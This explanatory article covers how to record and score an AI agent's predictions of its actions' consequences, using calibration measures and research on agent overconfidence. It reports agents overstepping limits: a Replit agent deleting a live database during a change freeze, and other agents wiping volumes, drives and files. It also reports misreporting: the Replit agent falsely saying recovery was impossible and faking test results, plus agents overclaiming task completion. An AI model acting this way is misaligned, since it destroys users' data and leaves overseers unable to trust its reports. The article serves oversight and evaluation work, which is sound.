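# Checking an AI agent's predictions of what its actions will do

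## What it means to check an agent's predictions

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, calling other programs, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent that plans relies on some expectation of what each action will cause. That expectation is a *consequence prediction*, even if the agent never states it. Checking a prediction means finding out whether it is right and whether the agent actually uses it, without relying on what the agent says about either.

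In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems (Fortune, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that it was impossible to recover the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. According to Lemkin's post of 19 July, reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), the agent also said that every version of the database had been destroyed, but the rollback worked.

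The agent's message was a consequence prediction that the data would stay lost if Lemkin ran the rollback, which he could still do. He could have tested it without relying on the agent. Replit's own quick-start documentation, which The Stack looked up, listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. That passage was about the development environment, and Replit began separating development from live databases only after the incident, so the documentation was a strong reason to doubt the agent but not proof. Running the rollback proved the agent wrong. Analytics India Magazine reported the loss as irreversible and cited the agent's own logs as confirmation, but the logs could not confirm the message because both came from the same agent.

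The incident also contains an earlier, less clear prediction. According to screenshots that Lemkin shared, the agent wrote after the deletion that it had assumed its command would be safe. The only record of that assumption is the account the agent generated when questioned afterward, and Lemkin never published the full sequence of prompts, as The Stack pointed out. Anyone can check whether the rollback claim was right, but the assumption of safety may never have existed in any form that affected what the agent did.

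### Where a prediction can sit

An agent's *policy* chooses an action based on the situation so far. Predicting what that action will do is a different job. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes a typical planning system in which a policy chooses actions and a separate dynamics model estimates the next state from the current state and a proposed action. Many agents don't have separate parts for these two jobs, so a prediction of an action's consequences can appear in any of three places.

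The *stated prediction* is the easiest to find. The agent puts it into words or numbers, like the claim about the rollback, so anyone can read it and keep a copy. But a language model can generate a confident sentence about consequences that played no part in its choice of action.

A prediction can instead come from a separate *consequence model*, which many papers call a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions. Given a candidate action, it returns a probability distribution over the new state, the next observation, the reward, any safety cost, and whether the episode ends. A planner can feed the predicted state back in with another action, and repeat this to compare whole courses of action before taking one. A checker can also get the model's prediction for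 an action that nobody has carried out, including one the agent rejected.

A consequence model may represent only what its training rewarded. The game-playing system MuZero, one of the examples in the survey by Wang and colleagues, learns to predict rewards and values well enough to search for good moves, but it never reconstructs what it observes. Such a model can represent two histories identically because they lead to the same reward, even if they differ in the one fact that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. A model trained to predict how many gigabytes a deletion will free could do so very accurately without representing whether the deletion breaks a program.

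In the third case, the prediction can't be read directly because it exists only in the agent's activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an output) or in the pattern of its behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which developers train a policy on imagined sequences of events from a consequence model, then deploy the policy without the model. The policy no longer uses any prediction, but it keeps the regularities and biases of the predictions it learned from. Parmar counts this among the main obstacles to auditing, because the safety-relevant information is in high-dimensional codes with no direct physical meaning. Researchers can try to recover that information with a *probe*, a small model trained to read one particular fact from the activations.

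Behaviour alone can also imply a prediction. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes an agent at PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent hit an obstacle in a staging environment (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and deleted a storage volume to get past it. The volume held the live database and its backups. When the founder later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An observer who assumed the agent meant no harm could have inferred roughly the same prediction from the deletion itself. The agent's explanation is plausible, but it adds very little evidence about what the agent predicted when it acted.

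### An agent, a full disk and a folder

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free space on a nearly full disk. The agent finds a large folder of old build files, the compiled output of earlier versions of a program. It proposes to delete the folder and predicts that this won't break anything. The engineer has to decide whether to allow the deletion.

Agents have badly mishandled ordinary requests like this one. In *Bad news*, a series of posts from August, Sebastien Guillemot (2026) described asking Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a way to stop agents from filling a disk with temporary files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the job ended with the developer losing the home directory, 700 GB of data and a week's work.

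"Nothing else will break" combines several predictions. One is that the command will act only on the intended folder. That prediction failed in a case the AI Incident Database lists as *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*. A user reported that Google's coding tool ran a delete command on the whole drive while clearing a project cache.

Another is that the folder contains what it appears to contain. In September 2026, an agent rebuilding a test environment encountered Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into live working files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, based on a Reddit post that its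 writer has since removed.

The last is that no other program needs the files, which is the hardest to check by looking in the folder. A monthly job that packages old versions for a customer might read from the folder, and the damage would appear weeks after the deletion.

### Four questions about one prediction

Is the prediction accurate? Does it cohere with the agent's other predictions? Does the agent act on it? Does the agent report it honestly? It is tempting to run these together into a single question about whether the agent knows what it is doing, but the answers come apart. Take two stated predictions about the folder:

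- If the folder goes, the chance that tonight's build fails is 2%.
- If the folder goes, the chance that any build fails this week is 1%.

The engineer deletes the folder and every build that week succeeds, so both predictions look accurate, as far as anyone can tell from one week. But the predictions are incoherent. Tonight's build is one of this week's builds, so the chance that some build fails this week cannot be smaller than the chance that tonight's build fails, and at least one of the agent's numbers must be wrong. Coherence checks are useful in practice because the engineer could have caught this error before deleting anything. They cannot establish that predictions are accurate, though, because an agent can be coherent and still be mistaken about everything.

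One result is weak evidence about accuracy, because an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. Judging accuracy takes many predictions and at least two measures. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the deletions to which an agent gives an 80% chance of being harmless, about 80% should be harmless. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions rank harmless deletions as safer than harmful ones. If 95 of 100 deletions are harmless and the agent gives each one a 95% chance of being harmless, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so an engineer can't use its predictions to decide which five to stop. Scoring formulas can measure both properties. Either can also change with the *horizon*, the number of steps or length of time between a prediction and the event it concerns, so an agent that predicts tonight's build well may be useless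 for predicting next month's packaging job.

Planning makes accuracy harder still to judge. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose deleting any of ten folders carries a true 5% risk of breaking something, and the agent's estimates are spread evenly from 1% to 9%. The average estimate is exactly right, but an agent looking for the safest deletion picks the folder it rated at 1%, where the true risk is five times the prediction. A checker therefore has to score predictions for the actions the agent chose, because an average over every action it considered will make the agent look more accurate than it is.

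Wang and colleagues argue that accurate predictions alone do not make an agent safe, because a whole decision process lies between prediction and action. The Guillemot incident shows how soon a harmful action can follow a correct prediction. Claude Fable had started a new copy of itself to review the clean-up script, but Anthropic's software treated the job as risky and switched it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), describes what followed. Opus 4.8 ran a test that compared the script's targets with the home directory, and the test correctly marked the home directory as something the script must not delete. Opus 4.8 then tried to remove the test's leftovers, but the command reused the variable in which the test had stored the path to the home directory, and so deleted the home directory.

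So the system had produced the right answer, but its next command went against that answer. According to this account, the cause was a programming mistake. An agent that stated a danger and then disregarded it would also have left the disk empty, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

A stated prediction is honest, in the sense used here, if it matches the expectation in the agent's own processing. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent's false claim about the rollback was honest. According to Fortune, he thought the agent had either fabricated its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Giving the agent the documentation would fix the lack of information but not the fabrication. A dishonest prediction can also look accurate. If the agent internally estimates a 30% chance of a broken build but reports 2% to get approval, and the build happens to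 survive, the prediction will be recorded as a good one.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent when its result does not depend on trusting what the agent says. Checks can be more or less independent, and each way of making them independent has a drawback.

**Outcomes** are the most obvious source. To use them, someone must record the prediction before the action, the action must go ahead, and the check must wait until the period the prediction covers has ended. Someone or something other than the agent must also observe the outcome, which is easy to overlook when the agent runs the tests too. Lemkin complained, in posts that The Register quoted, that Replit's agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had misrepresented the result of a unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of code). If the agent in the disk example deletes the folder and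 then reports that all builds passed, the engineer has a second prediction from the agent but no observed outcome. The engineer can easily get one by reading the build server's own log. A greater drawback is that outcomes are known only after the damage is done.

**Another model** can give its opinion beforehand, and a *predictive guardrail* is a component that does so routinely, warning about a proposed action or blocking it. For this to help, the second model has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two predictors misses one dangerous deletion in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same deletion about once in a hundred. If the second is a copy with the same blind spots, both will miss it once in ten, and the second opinion adds confidence without catching any more errors. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that when a model evaluates an agent,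 the value of the evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the agent and whether its simulated conditions cover the real ones. They warn that shared representations and shared data create common failures. A new copy of the same agent, like the reviewer that Claude Fable started, is about the weakest form of second opinion. It may catch a careless error, but it has learned the same things from the same data.

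**A sandbox**, an isolated copy of the environment, lets the checker carry out the action and look at the result without risk to the real environment. This works only if the isolation holds, and in three recent accidents people had assumed that it would without testing it. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, the agent that followed the Windows junctions was rebuilding a testing environment, and Guillemot's home directory disappeared during a test of safeguards against deletion. The sandbox also has to match the real environment closely. If the copy leaves out the monthly packaging job, deleting the folder there will break nothing, and the test will confirm the agent's mistaken prediction because both the sandbox and the agent left out the job.

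**Access to internals** means reading the agent's activations instead of relying on what it says. The checker needs the network itself, which companies that sell access to closed models seldom give to outsiders, and cases with known answers to confirm that a probe measures what it is supposed to. Because this evidence doesn't depend on the agent's choice of words, it is useful for checking honesty, where outcomes help least. If the agent said a build had a 2% chance of breaking but its activations showed an estimate of 30%, that would be a reason to doubt its honesty even if the build didn't break. But the evidence still comes from the agent, so it can't establish by itself whether a prediction is accurate. If the agent has never come across the packaging job, its activations will contain the same mistake as its words.

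## Getting a prediction on record before the action

Replit's agent did not mention its assumption that the action was safe until the database was gone, which was too late for anyone to check it. A checker can judge a prediction fairly only if it is recorded in writing before the agent acts and a later observation could contradict it.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores an agent's beliefs about its surroundings as statements of the form C ∧ A ⇒ Y, meaning that if condition C holds and the agent takes action A, observable consequence Y follows. In one test, set in a text-based household simulation, an agent holding a mug predicted "the mug becomes cool" and gave the command to cool it with the fridge. The game returned "Nothing happens" because the agent was standing across the kitchen. That line was enough to refute the prediction, but no single line of output could refute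 "nothing else will break", so the engineer with the full disk must make some choices before asking the agent for a prediction.

### The event, and who decides whether it happened

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments for a US intelligence research agency, wants questions that pass a "clairvoyance test". Tetlock (2015) explains in *Edge Master Class 2015* that such a question resolves within a set time and leaves almost no room for debate. Questions this precise tend to be about small things, while people care about big ones, so Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of small questions that each bear on the big one. For the folder, these might cover tonight's build, the nightly backup and every scheduled job over the next month. They are not equivalent to "nothing else will break", but they cover much of what the engineer would care about.

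Even carefully written questions sometimes turn out to have no valid answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions about coming events, and an expert resolved 100 of them by hand. Three had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the sources specified for the other two never published the figure. Forecasters annul such questions, and a record of an agent's predictions likewise needs a verdict other than right or wrong. Wang, Yuan and colleagues call a test inconclusive if nobody saw condition C hold, or if the outcome was missing or ambiguous. If the build server is offline tonight, for example, the prediction about tonight's build is inconclusive. This rule has to be set before the action, or whoever reads the result can count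 a missing log as a success.

An agent is a poor judge of whether its own actions worked. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied failures in AppWorld, a test suite in which coding agents operate personal apps and the apps' databases show what happened. Among agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures were false claims of completion. Having a second language model check the agent's account doesn't fix this, because the judging models took confident closing language as evidence of success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) instead compares agents' claims with the records of their own tool calls, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation group METR have all reported overclaiming.

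A model judges better when it looks for the evidence itself. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of a web-searching agent, with a fourth agent built on a different model to break ties, and estimate that this resolver errs about 4.9% of the time. However, the three copies were biased against annulling questions, and on their own would not have annulled any of the 1,499. For the disk, the build server's exit codes should determine the outcome wherever they can, and a person or a model should read logs only for events that no exit code captures.

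### How far ahead, and in what form

A short horizon gives more results sooner. A longer one can catch the monthly packaging job, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to break. The engineer should set the horizon by the slowest process that could reveal damage, which here means at least 35 days, so that every monthly job runs once. The record must include the horizon, because how far ahead a prediction looks can greatly affect its accuracy. Tetlock reports that the best forecasters in the tournaments did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary ones did at 80.

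The agent can state its prediction as a probability or as a description of the state it expects. A probability shows how sure the agent is, and simple formulas can score it, but it covers only the event that someone thought to ask about. A description can also reveal errors that nobody anticipated. For example, if the agent predicts that the disk will fall to 73% full and it falls to 40%, the command has deleted something else. However, someone must decide how closely a description has to match the result, and a description alone doesn't show how confident the agent is.

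It is possible to have both. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a consequence model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print when it finishes. Its output has separate fields, one of which is the type of error, if any. The probability of a clean run comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels in that field, rescaled to sum to one:

p(clean) = q(clean) / Σ q(c)

Here q(c) is the model's raw probability for label c, and the sum runs over all the allowed labels. If the model puts 0.72 on a clean run, 0.06 on a missing file, 0.02 on running out of memory and the remaining 0.20 on text that isn't a valid label, p(clean) is 0.72/0.80, or 90%. An engineer who can't see the raw probabilities has to ask the agent to state a probability instead.

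### One action or the whole task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates before, during and after coding tasks. Each estimate was the probability that an agent built on a given model would succeed at the task, given the information available at the time. This *task-level* target is convenient because tasks often come with tests that settle whether the agent succeeded. But it is nearly useless in the folder example, where the task is to free disk space. Deleting the folder will free space, so an agent that gives a 99% chance of success will be right even if the deletion breaks the packaging job.

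An *action-level* target is what one action changes in the environment. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) sets out how the two are related. Let V(s) be the probability that the agent, continuing as it usually does, completes the task from state s. The probability of success after action a is the average of V over the states that a might lead to:

Q(s, a) = E[V(s′) | s, a]

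The action's *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of completing its task now, 90% after deleting the folder and 85% after compressing some logs. The advantages are 10 and 5 points, so deleting the folder is better by 5 points. But V depends on everything the agent does later. A destructive action can have a high Q because the agent is good at repairing damage, or because the definition of success doesn't count the damage.

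A checker who cares about side effects should ask the agent to predict what will happen both with and without the action. Suppose a scheduled job fails in 6% of months regardless of what anyone deletes. If the agent forecasts an 8% chance of failure in the month after a deletion, it attributes only two percentage points to the deletion. Only one of the two futures will happen, so the engineer can't compare the other forecast with an outcome.

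### When to ask, and which copy

Asking for a prediction just before the command runs may be too late. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They cut its reasoning off at many points and forced it to pick a move. The move it picked stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions the reasoning also contained an explicit commitment to a move, and in all but a handful the forced choice had settled before that commitment, with a median lead of 523 tokens (word fragments). This is one fairly small model in a toy world, but the result suggests that an agent asked for a forecast at the end of its reasoning may have already settled on its action, in which case the forecast may be closer to a justification.

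Asking for a prediction about each candidate action before the agent chooses one avoids this, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues do it that way. However, the question can change what the agent does. An agent that has just written "8% chance that a scheduled job fails" may go and read the list of scheduled jobs. That extra check is welcome, but the record then describes how the agent behaves when asked for predictions, and it may behave differently when nobody asks.

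One way to avoid this is to save the agent's state, ask a copy with the same context, and let the original continue without being asked. The copy's answer can't influence the original's action, but it may not explain that action either, partly because two runs from the same starting point can reason differently. Okcu and colleagues asked about the grid in separate runs of the model and describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way.

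The alternative is a fresh copy that gets the task and the proposed action but none of the agent's reasoning. This avoids bias toward a plan the copy has already argued for, but the copy may predict something different from the agent. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, one instance saw only the task and the existing code and put the chance of success at 45%, while another that saw the finished patch put it at 82%. The patch failed, so the instance with less information was closer in this case. Okcu and colleagues also found that when they transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the forced move followed the transplanted text. A copy without the agent's reasoning is therefore a different predictor in an important sense, and an engineer who wants to find out what this agent predicted needs the copy with the full context.

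### A complete record

For the folder, the whole record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete /srv/builds/old and everything in it, once |
| Situation | 1 TB disk, 94% full; folder holds 212 GB; no links lead out of it |
| Event | At least one scheduled job on the build server ends with an error code |
| Judge | The scheduler's own log, which the agent cannot edit |
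| Horizon | 35 days from the deletion |
| Probability | 8% with the deletion, 6% without it |
| Expected state | Folder gone; disk 73% full; no file outside the folder changed |
| No verdict if | The log is missing, or someone restores the folder within 35 days |
| Time of asking | Before the agent chose between deleting the folder and compressing logs |
| Source | A copy of the agent with its full context; the original never saw the question |
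| Storage | Time-stamped before the action, where the agent cannot write |

The packaging job is deliberately left out of the event. The engineer and the agent might both be unaware that the job exists, but the scheduler will log its failure anyway.

An agent given no guidance might instead write, "Removing the old build files should be safe and is unlikely to cause significant problems." If the packaging job fails three weeks later, this prediction can still be defended because "unlikely" allowed for a failure, one failed job may not be "significant", and the real problem may have been that the job relied on old files. The prediction also has no deadline, so even a month without problems doesn't show that it was right, although it will look right whenever the engineer gets lucky.

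### Predictions that agents make unprompted

Filling in an eleven-field record for every command would be excessive. If agents already predicted consequences as they worked, a checker could collect those predictions and require the full record only for risky actions.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested whether agents look ahead when they easily can. They gave nine models that handle images and text a tool for previewing the result of an action. The agents crossed a frozen lake with holes in it, navigated rooms, controlled a robot arm and played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In these tasks the tool ran the action in a copy of the true environment, so inaccurate previews can't explain the results. The instructions described the tool, showed an example and recommended it for uncertain moves. The table shows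 average success over the four tasks for five of the models.

| Model | Episodes with at least one preview | Success without the tool | Tool optional | Tool compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

GPT-5 never used the tool on questions about pictures, where a video generator supplied the previews. Agents also misused about 15% of the previews they requested. Some misread the result, and others kept replanning after each preview without making progress. Qian and colleagues also note that agents used the tool to confirm a single guess, which a plausible-looking preview could entrench even if it was wrong. They suggest that agents simulate several possibilities and compare them.

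Part of the drop in success when previews were compulsory may come from the set-up, which makes it weaker evidence against making agents predict than it looks. Each preview used up one of the 15 turns in an episode. GPT-5-mini averaged almost ten previews in episodes of about 13 turns, which left it three or four turns for real moves. The lost turns can't explain all of the drop, since GPT-5 kept about seven turns for real moves, close to what it used without the tool, and its success still fell by nine points. On the frozen lake, where a wrong step ends the episode, previews raised GPT-5's success from 77% to 89% when they were optional and 91% when they were compulsory. The study included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5, so its usage rates are a poor guide to later agents.

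An agent that ignores the tool may still make predictions in its reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) measured how accurate such predictions were. The team further trained a Qwen model to predict what an environment will return after a given action. They ran the model before and after this training on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They picked out the turns where the reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen next, compared each prediction with the real output, and marked it correct if the two were "semantically consistent". Prediction accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and the task score rose from 33.25 to 39.55.

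One task shows how a better prediction can help. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server, Postfix, kept rejecting the list's address as an unknown user. Before the training, the model predicted that a routing rule would be enough because Postfix would check the recipient only after routing the message. It kept changing the routing until time ran out. The trained model predicted that Postfix would reject the address before looking at the routing, so it added the address to the table of known recipients, and all the tests passed. The Qwen Team take the rise in accuracy as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better scores. The mailing-list case is consistent with this, but the training could also have improved prediction and scores separately.

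The accuracy figures also leave out every turn in which the model wrote no prediction, which could distort the comparison between before and after training. Suppose a model writes predictions in 40 turns and gets 28 right, or 70%. After training, it does equally well on those 40 turns but also predicts the output of 20 trivial commands and gets them all right. Its accuracy rises to 48 out of 60, or 80%, even though it has not improved on the original 40 turns. If the new predictions were about harder turns, its accuracy could fall instead. To detect these effects, a checker would need to know how many turns contained a prediction before and after training, and ideally would also ask the model for predictions on a random sample of the turns where it made none.

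Silent turns may also be where the dangerous mistakes are, because an agent has little reason to write out an expectation it takes for granted. And a prediction about the next output can be correct and still miss the harm. A successful delete command on Linux normally prints nothing, so if an agent predicted no output after deleting the folder, its prediction would be correct even though the packaging job failed three weeks later.

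## Scoring predictions against what happened

Suppose the engineer has kept 100 records like the one for the folder, each covering one of the agent's actions. In each one, the agent gave a 90% chance that nothing would break, but something broke in 30 of the 100 cases. The agent was too confident, but the engineer needs a formula to measure how inaccurate its predictions were and whether another agent's would have been better.

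### Turning forecasts into scores

The most common formula is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Each prediction scores (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of these, and lower is better. The engineer's 70 successes score 0.01 each and the 30 failures score 0.81 each, which averages to 0.25. The agent would have got the same 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and 0.21 by answering 70% every time.

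The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. If that probability is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an agent states probability p for an action whose true chance is q, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on what the agent states, and it is zero only when p equals q. Stating 90% when the true chance is 70% adds (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04, which raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.25. Averaging the absolute difference between p and the outcome isn't a proper score. With a true chance of 70%, the expected difference is 0.7 − 0.4p, so the agent does best by stating 100%. The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecast doesn't affect whether the action goes ahead.

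The *log score* is also proper. It is −ln of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, again averaged, and lower is better. The 90% forecasts score 0.76 and a flat 70% scores 0.61. The two rules differ most at the extremes. If an agent gives a harm a 1% chance and the harm occurs, that prediction gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of 4.6. If the agent gave it 0.01%, the Brier score barely rises, to 1.00, but the log score doubles to 9.2. A forecast of exactly 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite log score, so people who use the rule usually limit how close to 0 or 1 a forecast can go.

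A single average doesn't show where the errors are. For that, the engineer can sort the predictions into bands and build a *reliability table*. Here is one for a different agent whose 100 actions also included 70 successes:

| Stated chance of success | Actions | Successes | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 41 | 82% | 13 points |
| 85% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 15 points |
| 65% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 25 points |

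*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of the gaps in each band, ignoring their direction and weighting each band by its number of actions. Here it is 0.5 × 13 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 25 = 16 points, usually written as 0.16.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This agent's AUROC is 0.69. The agent that answered 90% every time ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

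The second agent's Brier score is 0.21, no better than predicting 70% for every action, because its overconfidence cancels out the benefit of its ranking. The engineer can correct the overconfidence by *recalibrating*, which here means reading 95% as 82%, 85% as 70% and 65% as 40%. This lowers the Brier score to 0.185 on these 100 actions, though the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. Recalibrating the first agent only changes every 90% to 70%, so its predictions still have no discrimination.

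ECE is therefore a poor guide when used alone. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether small coding models had succeeded at a task. One model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, solved 22.5% of a set of shell tasks. An estimate based on the probabilities of the model's output tokens, rescaled to match observed success, had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.006. But its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and its Brier score was 0.175, about the same as forecasting 22.5% for every task. An estimate based on the model's activations had a worse ECE, 0.093, but an AUROC of 0.73. Someone choosing by ECE alone would pick the first estimate, even though only the second helped distinguish solved tasks from failed ones.

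### Why rare harms escape

These methods need failures to work with, and the harms that matter most may be too rare to supply any. Let r be the chance that an action causes harm. The chance of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 deletions without harm, the engineer can rule out a risk above about 3% per deletion. To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 deletions without harm, which takes five months at 20 a day. If one of them does cause harm, the upper bound on the risk rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of deletions, and the same claim needs about 4,700 deletions in total.

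A more sophisticated scoring rule doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each deletion has a 1% risk of causing harm, and one agent predicts 1% while another predicts 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that 100 deletions cause no harm, in which case the agent that understated the risk gets better Brier and log scores. Averaged over many repetitions, the accurate agent's Brier score is better, but only by 0.00008 per deletion.

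The 3,000 deletions must also be comparable and fail independently. Suppose one folder in a hundred feeds a job that the agent doesn't know about, and deleting such a folder breaks the job 10% of the time. If nothing else breaks, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, but the risk for those folders is a hundred times higher. A long run of deletions on one server is also weak evidence about faults that affect every server at once, and updating the model weakens the case for counting the old record at all. The engineer can instead score a more common warning sign, such as commands that touch a file outside the intended folder. This gives results sooner, but only about harms that come with that warning sign.

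### Forecasting success on coding tasks

AI agents fail coding tasks often enough for predictions about those tasks to be scored. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published estimates for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that each require substantial changes to several files. Three models attempted the tasks, and separate instances of each model, which could read the code but not run it, made the estimates. The table shows the averages.

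| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

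During the work, each model's estimates fell about equally for attempts that went on to succeed and attempts that went on to fail, with the two averages staying within five points of each other. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the agents were noticing trouble. Claude's average estimate dropped below its true success rate of 27% somewhere between the halfway and three-quarters checkpoints. A checker who measured only average overconfidence when the two matched would have found none, even though the AUROC was 0.52 at both checkpoints, close to guessing.

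Seeing the finished patch didn't clearly improve predictions. AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), but with 100 tasks none of these differences was statistically significant. In a smaller test on 25 patches, models didn't consistently favor their own work. GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (74% against 51%), but Gemini rated its own lower than GPT's (72% against 91%). Both models were overconfident about both sets.

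Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. In one example, a patch that failed was supposed to add a book identifier to search results on the site OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that later code would drop the new field from the output, and gave it a 25% chance.

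That reviewer clearly found something, but an instruction that simply lowered every forecast would also have reduced overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed, so the instruction had given it almost no help in telling them apart. *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to observed outcomes, worked better than the instruction when applied to estimates from the ordinary reviews. It brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction. GPT ranked the patches so poorly that its rescaled forecasts were probably all fairly close to 35%, which is enough for a low ECE. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models may have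 found real faults, though again the differences weren't statistically significant.

Agreement between the models was even less useful. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. They agreed so often because they expected nearly every attempt to succeed. With the bug-finding instruction, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

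### Newer models

All three of those models have since been superseded, but newer models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Scores ran from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable. The final score came from test cases that the agent never saw. After each run, the model read the log and forecast that score. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points on average.

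The models also gave a range meant to contain the score 80% of the time. For forecasts of a quantity, counting how often such ranges contain the result is the equivalent of a reliability table. The score fell within the range in 55% of runs, below it in 44%, and almost never above it. The agents missed this often despite having hours to test their own work, whereas Kaddour's reviewers couldn't run the code. The forecasts were much better at ranking attempts than at predicting their scores. Using them to choose among a model's eight attempts captured 41% of the improvement a perfect choice would have made.

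Current models do badly when asked for a plain yes-or-no judgement. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time.

In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the forecasts models made before starting work were somewhat more accurate. On two sets of command-line tasks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 points. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. Each model attempted each task 32 times, so its forecasts were compared with a fairly precise success rate rather than the result of a single run.

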